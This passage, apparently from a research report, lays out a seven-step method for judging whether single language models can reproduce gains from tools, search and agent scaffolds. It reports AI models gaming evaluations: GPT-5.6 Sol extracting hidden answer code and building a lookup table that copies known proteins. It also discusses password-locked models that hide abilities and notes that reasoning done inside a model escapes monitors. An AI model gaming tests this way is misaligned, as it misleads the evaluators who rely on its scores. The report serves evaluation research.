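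Their results also show how easily the compute-equivalent gain can overstate a tool's value. With Python, the 30-billion-weight model beat Qwen3-235B without tools on three contests. The larger model uses about seven times as many weights per token, so if both trained on the same amount of text, Python appears to be worth at least a factor of seven in compute. But the extra training had already made up most of the difference on two of the three contests, where the smaller model scored within 1.5 points of the larger one even without Python.

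On APEX 2025, the hardest contest, the 30-billion-parameter model solved 0% of the problems without Python and 16.7% with it. The odds ratio is therefore infinite, so there is no trend to extrapolate.

### Software and games

Developers have built elaborate scaffolds for software benchmarks. Davidson and colleagues estimated in 2023 that one of these, an agent called LATS, improved performance on short Python programs by as much as a more than tenfold increase in training compute would, at about 80 times the running cost. But recent system cards mostly give one score per model and benchmark, so they rarely show whether the gap between assisted and unaided scores is shrinking. Developers also use different scaffolds, such as Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, so a difference between two companies' models may come from either the model or the scaffold.

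Anthropic compared one agent with several on ProgramBench, where a model has to rebuild a program from its documentation and a copy it can run but not read. Fable 5.1 working alone passed 87.6% of the hidden tests. A team of five agents took half as long as the single agent to reach 60%. A lead agent that could create helpers was slower than the team but had the highest final score. Extra agents used more tokens but saved time, and a gap calculated only from final scores would not include the time saved.

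Games give a clearer example of an unaided successor overtaking an assisted predecessor. Anthropic reports that earlier Claude models struggled with Pokémon FireRed even with navigation aids and other tools, whereas Fable 5 finished the game from screenshots alone. Without a test of Fable 5 with those tools, we can't tell whether they would still make it faster or more reliable.

In another game, Slay the Spire, the gap grew. Keeping notes in files improved Fable 5's performance three times as much as it improved Opus 4.8's, and Fable 5 also reached the final act three times as often. A better model can make better use of the same help, so a growing gap doesn't mean the unaided model has stopped improving.

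### Which obstacles a falling gap can test

Whether a falling gap is evidence of internalization depends on what the tool does. *What Are Tools Anyway?* (Wang, Cheng and colleagues, 2024) divides tool functions into computation, perception (bringing in information from outside) and action (changing something outside). A calculator is used for computation, a clock for perception, and a program that posts messages for action. Training cannot enable a model to post a message without such a program, so that gap will remain.

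For computation, a falling gap can be good evidence of internalization, because exact calculation, trial-and-error search and checks such as running a test suite all start from information the model already has. A good test gives each generation of models new questions of the same difficulty and the same token budget. If the unaided score catches up while the assisted score still has room to rise, the model has probably internalized some of the work. ARC-AGI-2 comes closest to this kind of test, although its public and private puzzles are similar. Such a test is easy to arrange for arithmetic, since a tester can draw new random numbers of a fixed length for every model.

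For serial depth, the relevant gap is between level 1 and level 2. Scores on Humanity's Last Exam don't show what fits into one forward pass, because a model without tools can still write a chain of thought. The jump in OpenAI's scores for immediate four-digit multiplication is some evidence about the gap between the two levels.

On factual questions, the gap may shrink only because the questions have aged. Suppose a test has 120 questions about events in 2025, ten for each month. A model with a training cutoff at the end of June 2025 needs a search engine for 60 of them. A successor with a cutoff at the end of the year may need it for none, so the gap disappears. But the successor still needs search as much as its predecessor did to answer questions about last week. If the testers wrote new questions every month about the previous month, the gap would persist. A browsing benchmark with fixed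 answers ages in the same way.

The same goes for checks that measure something outside the model, such as how fast a program runs on a particular chip.

Many tools serve more than one function. Wang and colleagues point out that a search engine both computes, by ranking documents, and perceives, by fetching them. Anthropic's assisted score for Humanity's Last Exam combines the effects of search, page retrieval and code. Fable 5.1's remaining gap of 4.1 points between assisted and unaided scores could therefore come from calculations that a successor might learn to do alone, from facts that a later training cutoff would supply, or from both.

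## How an evaluator can judge which gains a single model will reproduce

Published scores can show that the gap between a system and a bare model is shrinking, but they seldom show why. An evaluator who can run the system learns more by testing its parts, and one who can also train a model on the system's outputs can measure how much of the gain that model reproduces. The seven steps below start with tests that take little effort and leave training until late. Researchers have tried most of the steps separately, but nobody has yet checked forecasts from the whole sequence against later models.

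### 1. Fix the level and the budget

The evaluator first decides what help the single model may keep when it tries to match the system. The model may have to answer immediately, or it may be allowed a chain of thought or a calculator. The evaluator also sets a budget for tokens per question, number of attempts and, for a looped model, number of loops.

The token budget can change the result more than the tools do. In *More compute, more capability*, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests leading models, ran agents on hacking exercises with different token limits. With 2.5 million tokens per task, the best models could complete exercises that take a skilled person about two hours, with an 80% success rate. With 50 million tokens, they could complete exercises that take a person 14 hours at the same success rate. But on HealthBench, a medical benchmark, every model stopped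 improving within its usual token budget.

If a system makes 50 attempts at each question, the model without help should also get 50 attempts. Otherwise the comparison mixes the effect of the help with the effect of extra computation. In Gan and Isola's experiment, voting over 50 answers from the unmodified model accounted for 10.3 points of the ensemble's 17.6-point gain.

In May 2026, AISI explained that its limit of 2.5 million tokens and its simple agent program understate what models can do, but keep success rates low enough to compare models. Results under this limit are poor evidence of what a model can't do. They can also distort forecasts, because newer models gain more from extra tokens. Progress over the past year looks about 60% faster at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million.

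A generous budget can overstate what a model has internalized, because the model alone may match the system only by writing out the same search. It helps to report results at two budgets, the system's own and the one at which people would use the single model.

### 2. Switch the system's parts on and off

Search engines, Python and verifiers are easy to identify as parts. Gundlach, Brown and colleagues list others that an evaluator might overlook, such as written guidance for particular kinds of task, calls to other models, voting, and steps in which the model criticizes or summarizes its own work.

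Suppose a system has three parts: retrieval (R), Python (P) and a verifier (V). The evaluator runs all eight combinations on the same questions. These scores are invented:

| None | R | P | V | R + P | R + V | P + V | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 50 | 36 | 34 | 60 | 57 | 44 | 72 |

The whole system scores 42 points higher than the bare model. Adding the verifier to the bare model raises the score by 4 points, but removing it from the full system lowers the score by 12. The verifier contributes more in the full system because it can only pick out a right answer if some attempt produced one, and retrieval and Python make that more common. Because the parts work better together, their separate gains over the bare model (20, 6 and 4) add up to only 30 points, while the losses from removing each one (28, 15 and 12) add up to 55.

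To divide the 42 points, the evaluator can imagine building the system in every possible order and average what each part adds when it arrives. Three parts have six orders. The verifier comes first in two of them and adds 4, follows only retrieval in one and adds 7, follows only Python in one and adds 8, and comes last in two and adds 12:

(4 + 4 + 7 + 8 + 12 + 12) ÷ 6 ≈ 7.8

The same calculation gives about 23.8 for retrieval and 10.3 for Python, and the three shares add up to 42. Economists call this average the Shapley value.

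The average can be the wrong number for a particular decision. If a developer removes only the verifier, the score falls by 12 points, more than the verifier's average share of 7.8. Small shares are also uncertain. With 500 questions, each score has a standard error of about two points, so the 4-point gain from adding the verifier alone could be partly chance. The number of combinations doubles with every part, so a system with ten parts has 1,024, and the evaluator would have to test a sample of orders.

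It isn't always clear what turning tools "off" means, either. If a model keeps inventing program output after Python is removed, as Cheng and colleagues' model did, its score without tools reflects the invented output as well as the missing tool.

The control logic can matter too, though the evidence conflicts. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) compared three arrangements, which were a simple loop of acting and checking the result, a team of planner, actor and rater, and a plan written first and then carried out. It tested five models on 139 tasks that involve browsing, reading files and several steps of reasoning. For Claude Opus 4.7 on the harder tasks, the best arrangement beat the worst by 28 points after Starace excluded runs affected by a software fault, or by 14 points with failed runs counted as wrong. Within the Claude family, the most capable model gained the most from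 the elaborate arrangements on these harder tasks, so models don't necessarily depend less on the arrangement as they improve.

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, found almost no difference in a similar comparison. Its *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) compared Claude Code and Codex, which Anthropic and OpenAI had tuned for their own models, with METR's general-purpose agent programs. When METR repeatedly resampled the results, Claude Code beat METR's simple loop in 50.7% of samples with Claude Opus 4.5, and Codex beat METR's program in only 14.5% of samples with GPT-5.

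Two features of Starace's experiment might explain the disagreement. The simple loop used a different web tool from the other two arrangements, so some of the difference may come from the tool. Starace also switched off the models' reasoning mode, and a separate planning stage may have replaced reasoning that the models would otherwise have done themselves. An evaluator who wants to know what a model can do without a planner should leave the model's reasoning mode on.

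Once the gain is divided, the evaluator can make a first guess at what stands in the way of each part:

| Part | Average gain | Likely obstacle | What might replace the part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieval | 23.8 | Missing facts | Training on the same pages, if they already exist |
| Python | 10.3 | Slips in long calculations, or their cost | Practice, or more written steps |
| Verifier | 7.8 | Depends on what it checks | Practice at checking, if the question and the answer determine the verdict |

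A single model may be able to reproduce only part of the gain that comes from Python. It can check a small sum in its chain of thought, but Lin and Xu give the example of a system of 1,000 linear equations, which Python solves in one line. Without Python, a model would have to write out a million coefficients before doing any arithmetic.

Some of the gain may also come from cheating, because a model that can run code can sometimes find the answers. In July 2026, AISI reported cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* describes how Sol extracted hidden source code containing information about the expected answer. When METR counted exploiting the tests as failure, it estimated that Sol had a 50% chance of completing a task that takes a human 11.3 hours. When METR counted it as success, the estimate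 exceeded the range that METR trusts. The evaluator therefore has to read transcripts before treating a gain from Python as a gain from calculation.

### 3. Randomize the fetched facts

A model may fetch a page and then answer from memory. An evaluator can test for this by changing the facts on the page. Suppose the question is when a bridge opened, and the page gives 1931. The evaluator changes the year to 1947 wherever it appears, and also asks the question without the page.

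| Answer with no page | Answer with the altered page | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong | 1947 | The model needs the page |
| 1931 | 1947 | The weights hold the fact, but the model follows the page |
| 1931 | 1931 | The answer comes from the weights |
| Wrong | 1931 | The original date is still somewhere in the prompt, or the page helped the model recall it |

The run without a page is essential because an answer of 1947 shows only that the model read the page, not that it lacked the fact. The alteration also has to be plausible and consistent with the rest of the page. If the page still says that the bridge had its fiftieth anniversary in 1981, a model might work out the true date.

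A model may be able to learn the content of a page it currently has to look up. Suppose that excluding pages published after the model's training cutoff lowers the invented system's score from 72 to 56. Then 16 points of the 42-point gain depend on newer pages, and the model might be able to internalize the other 26.

*ReproBAIT* (Muthupandiyan, Dur and colleagues, 2026) varied the supplied information in a simpler way. It tested how well coding agents could rebuild published biological AI tools without internet access, given training data and either the original paper's abstract or the whole paper. For ProteinMPNN, which proposes protein sequences for a given structure, the rebuilt tools averaged 84.5% of the original's score with the abstract and 92.2% with the whole paper.

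The paper therefore made little difference, perhaps because the agents could design the tool themselves or because they remembered the published one. Another model checked the transcripts and found signs of remembered details in 17 of 24 attempts at ProteinMPNN, compared with 3 of 24 for a tool whose code had never been public. These signs don't show how much the memories helped. A more direct test would be to alter a detail in the paper and check whether the rebuilt tool includes the change.

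### 4. Lengthen the chain of dependent steps

Problems that take more steps usually have longer prompts, so a fall in accuracy could come from the added length. The evaluator can avoid this by changing only the number of steps. For example, a prompt can list 200 people, each with exactly one successor, and the model must name the person who comes k places after Anna. The prompt is equally long whether k is 2 or 64.

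The model answers each version twice, once immediately and once with a chain of thought. If only the immediate answers get worse as k rises, the written steps are carrying out computation that the model's layers don't. If both get worse gradually, errors are probably accumulating. A model that follows each link correctly 98% of the time will be right 92% of the time after four links, 72% after 16 and 27% after 64. A sudden drop in accuracy instead suggests a limit on the number of steps or tokens.

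A network could get good results at k = 64 without performing 64 steps in sequence, by combining links in pairs, as with the cup shuffles, and reaching 64 in six rounds. The list should also connect all 200 people in a single loop, because a shorter loop can create an accidental shortcut. If Anna's chain returns to her after five people, the model only has to follow as many links as the remainder when k is divided by five.

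Poor results don't prove a limit either. In the NVIDIA contest's bit puzzles, which are all about the same length whatever their rule, Patel's model solved 88% of the puzzles whose rule used one copy of the input, 76% with two copies and 50% with three. But each extra copy also increases the number of possible choices, from 22 to 462 and then 9,240, so the decline doesn't isolate the effect of sequential steps. Agnihotri and colleagues' method later removed most of the decline.

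### 5. Measure the forward derivation and the catalogue

If the system searches by trial and error, the evaluator can write a solver that takes only forced steps, with no guessing, and measure the share of cases it finishes. That share is a rough guide to how much a model could learn by imitating straightforward written solutions. In the contest, the solver finished 100% of the cipher cases and close to none of the cryptarithms, and the model learned only the cipher.

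When the share is low, a catalogue may still replace the search. The evaluator lists the patterns that recur across problems and asks whether a model could memorize the candidates for each one. The contest winners' cryptarithm catalogue had 4,205 patterns. Even at a generous 1,000 bits per pattern, the total is 4.2 million bits, which would fit in about 2 million weights at the two bits per weight that Allen-Zhu and Li measured. Patel's adapter had about 880 million trainable weights, far more than it needed to store the catalogue. Training is harder, because a model may have to see each entry hundreds of times to recall it reliably.

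Catalogues grow quickly with the size of the problem. The winners' program had to go through about 220,000 combinations of two-digit numbers and operations. With four-digit numbers, there would be 2.2 billion. A catalogue's success at the tested size is therefore weak evidence that the method would work on problems twice as long.

| Share that forced steps solve | Catalogue | Reasonable expectation |
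|---|---|---|
| High | Any size | A model can probably learn the written solution |
| Low | Small | A model may memorize the candidates and check them |
| Low | Huge | The model will need an outside search or a long written one |

The evaluator's ingenuity limits this test, because a catalogue looks huge until someone finds the right pattern to index it by. Low coverage is a reason to look for a better method before forecasting that a single model will not reproduce the gain.

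### 6. Distill the system and test on larger problems

The most direct test is to train a model on the system's solutions and calculate the internalization ratio. A second model should practise the same questions for just as long without seeing the system's solutions, so that the evaluator can subtract the effect of practice. The test problems should be new, and some should be larger than any in the training data.

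Suppose, in another invented example, that on problems of the familiar size the starting model scores 20, the system 80 and the student 74. The student gains 54 points and the system gains 60, so the ratio is 0.90. On problems twice as long, the scores are 5, 70 and 12, and the ratio falls to about 0.11. The student has probably memorized common cases or learned a procedure that works only at one size. An evaluator who tested only familiar problems would have thought the student could almost replace the system.

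A model can also score high with a method that defeats the purpose of the test. The most complex tool in the experiment by Muthupandiyan and colleagues was RFdiffusion3, which generates new protein structures. GPT-5.6 Sol's versions matched the original's score on average, but 86% to 98% of their structures were nearly identical to known ones because Sol had built a lookup table instead of training a generator. The score didn't measure novelty, so only a separate comparison with known structures revealed the copying.

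A failed distillation is weaker evidence than a success on new, larger problems, because it can have several causes that have nothing to do with the task:

- The training text may leave out the important part, as Patel's hand-written solutions to the bit puzzles did.
- The student may be too small, or the training too short. The official training code for RFdiffusion3 also scored zero when Muthupandiyan and colleagues ran it for the 12 hours that the agents had. The agents' failures therefore don't show that they lacked the skill.
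- The student may have learned the method without using it. Some of Patel's solutions opened with words such as "Bit" or "Group", whereas the base model habitually began with "I". The trained model predicted the new text with 92% to 95% fidelity when it was shown the preceding words. Left to itself, it began with its usual opening and never entered the new method.

The last failure would be easy to miss and might be easy to fix, for example by supplying the first few words. METR's (2024) guidelines for drawing out a model's abilities separate such "spurious" failures from real ones. Bad formatting, refusals and submitting an unchecked answer with plenty of budget left are spurious, and the evaluator should fix them or count the run as a success. Faulty reasoning about a difficult concept is a real failure, and still counts as one if a serious attempt to improve it doesn't work.

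The guidelines also suggest trying the procedure on a "password-locked" model, which developers have trained to hide an ability unless the prompt contains a password. If the evaluator's methods can't recover an ability that is known to be there, their failure on another model is weak evidence that it lacks the ability. An evaluator can run a similar control for distillation by using the same recipe on a task that the student can certainly learn. If that also fails, the recipe is at fault.

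When an evaluator tries many recipes, the best score will be partly luck. In the NVIDIA contest, the adapter with the highest public score in Patel's comparison got 85.6% on the public questions and 83.2% on the private ones. Patel's best private result was 86.0%, with a public score of 84.4%. Differences this small may be mostly chance, but they show why the final measurement needs questions that were not used to choose the student.

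### 7. State a forecast with its conditions

A useful forecast specifies the kind of problem, how recent its facts are, the performance level, the budget, the date and a probability. "The model will internalize Python" can't turn out wrong, because it has no level, budget or date.

In the first invented system, the bare model scored 30, the full system 72, and the full system with older pages 56. Suppose a distilled student scores 43 on new problems without tools. Its ratio is 13 ÷ 42, or 0.31, but it has recovered half of the 26 points that don't depend on newer pages. The evaluator might then write:

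- Within a year, the developer's next general model will score at least 43 on new questions of the same difficulty, without tools and with at most 50,000 tokens per question (80%).
- It will score at least 56 under the same conditions (35%).
- On questions that depend on events after its own training cutoff, search will still add at least ten points (95%).

The probabilities are as invented as the scores, and a real evaluator would have to judge them from earlier models. The 56 isn't a ceiling, because the next model may reason better than the whole of the old system. The second forecast could therefore come true without any internalization. The questions must also be new, and the "same difficulty" needs a check, such as how an older model does on them. If the next model has a later cutoff, the evaluator has to replace the questions about recent events.

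METR's guidelines recommend two checks that suit forecasts of what a model will internalize. Another team can try to improve the model's score substantially, and the evaluators can later compare their projection with what the model did. A record of these comparisons would show whether evaluators usually overestimate or underestimate internalization.

### How evaluators test with tools today

Evaluators of dangerous abilities mostly try to measure the most a model can do with help. METR's 2024 guidelines recommend giving the model the best available tools, including at least a chain of thought, a command line and a way to manage long tasks. The score should reflect what people could achieve with a moderate amount of further work, because users may find better prompts, and employees or people who steal the model may retrain it. METR described these recommendations as informed guesses. Its companion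 resources included research meant to inform a "safety margin" for later improvements.

AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, from July 2025, lists similar methods: better prompts, outside tools, choosing the best of several answers, agent programs, and groups of models that criticize each other. AISI suggests that the results could also serve as a low-effort forecast of future abilities. This is reasonable for gains from calculation or search, but a model's success with today's news in its prompt is no evidence that its successor will succeed without that news.

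The tests don't show exactly where the gains come from. In its December 2025 report, AISI found that better access to tools consistently raised scores on its hacking tests, according to techUK's *UK AI Security Institute releases inaugural Frontier AI Trends Report*. In March 2026, AISI reported that about 8% of its tasks were solved only when the budget rose from 10 to 50 million tokens, but it couldn't say precisely how much the agent program and the model each contributed. Switching parts on and off, as in step 2, would help to separate their contributions.

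The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for companies that build leading models, has a similar concern about specialized tools. Its *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026) warns that general-purpose models may reduce the expertise people need to use biological software, by choosing a tool, operating it and interpreting its output for the user. Testing the model and the tool separately could miss what a novice can do with both.

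### When restricting a tool limits an ability

A developer may try to make a model safer by cutting off web search, blocking a program or keeping a tool's code secret. This limits what the model can do only while it can't do the tool's work with its weights alone and can't get a substitute.

Restrictions on information and action last longest. A model can't learn in training what a private database will contain next month, and it can't operate laboratory equipment without a connection to it. Restrictions on calculation don't last as long, because the next model may do the calculation itself. They also do little to limit a model that can still write and run code, since it may write the missing program.

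Muthupandiyan and colleagues show that a substitute for a tool can be cheap to build. With only the abstract to describe the tool, Claude Opus 5 built versions that averaged 101% of ProteinMPNN's score, and attempts to reproduce ProteinMPNN cost about $19 each on average. The agent trained a separate program, so this isn't internalization. The score also covers only one function, which the agents optimized for directly, and no agent clearly reproduced RFdiffusion3. Still, the experiment shows that withholding code may not be enough to control access. The researchers had supplied the training data, so restricting data might be a stronger safeguard, which they recommend investigating.

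Developers can also try to keep dangerous knowledge out of the weights. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) removed text about potentially dangerous biology from the training data of language models. The filtered models kept their general abilities and resisted up to 300 million tokens of further training intended to restore the knowledge. Filtering may be less durable in open protein models, where AISI found in October 2026 that it worked selectively but wouldn't necessarily survive fine-tuning.

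Filtering training data and limiting search depend on each other, because an open search engine can supply a dangerous fact that the weights lack, and blocking search achieves little if the weights already contain it. An evaluator can detect whether they do by asking for the information with search switched off, provided that the test also overcomes refusals.

A restriction on a company's service has no effect on models that people can download and modify. AISI estimated in July 2026 that recent open models matched the hacking abilities of closed models released four to seven months earlier. If a safety argument relies on a model being unable to do something without a tool, the developer should therefore test for that ability again, without the tool, in every new model and after any substantial fine-tuning.

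Internalization can also make misuse harder to detect. A request to a search engine or a Python interpreter leaves a record that a monitor can inspect, and a written chain of thought may reveal the same work. If a later model does that work within a forward pass, the monitor sees only the answer.
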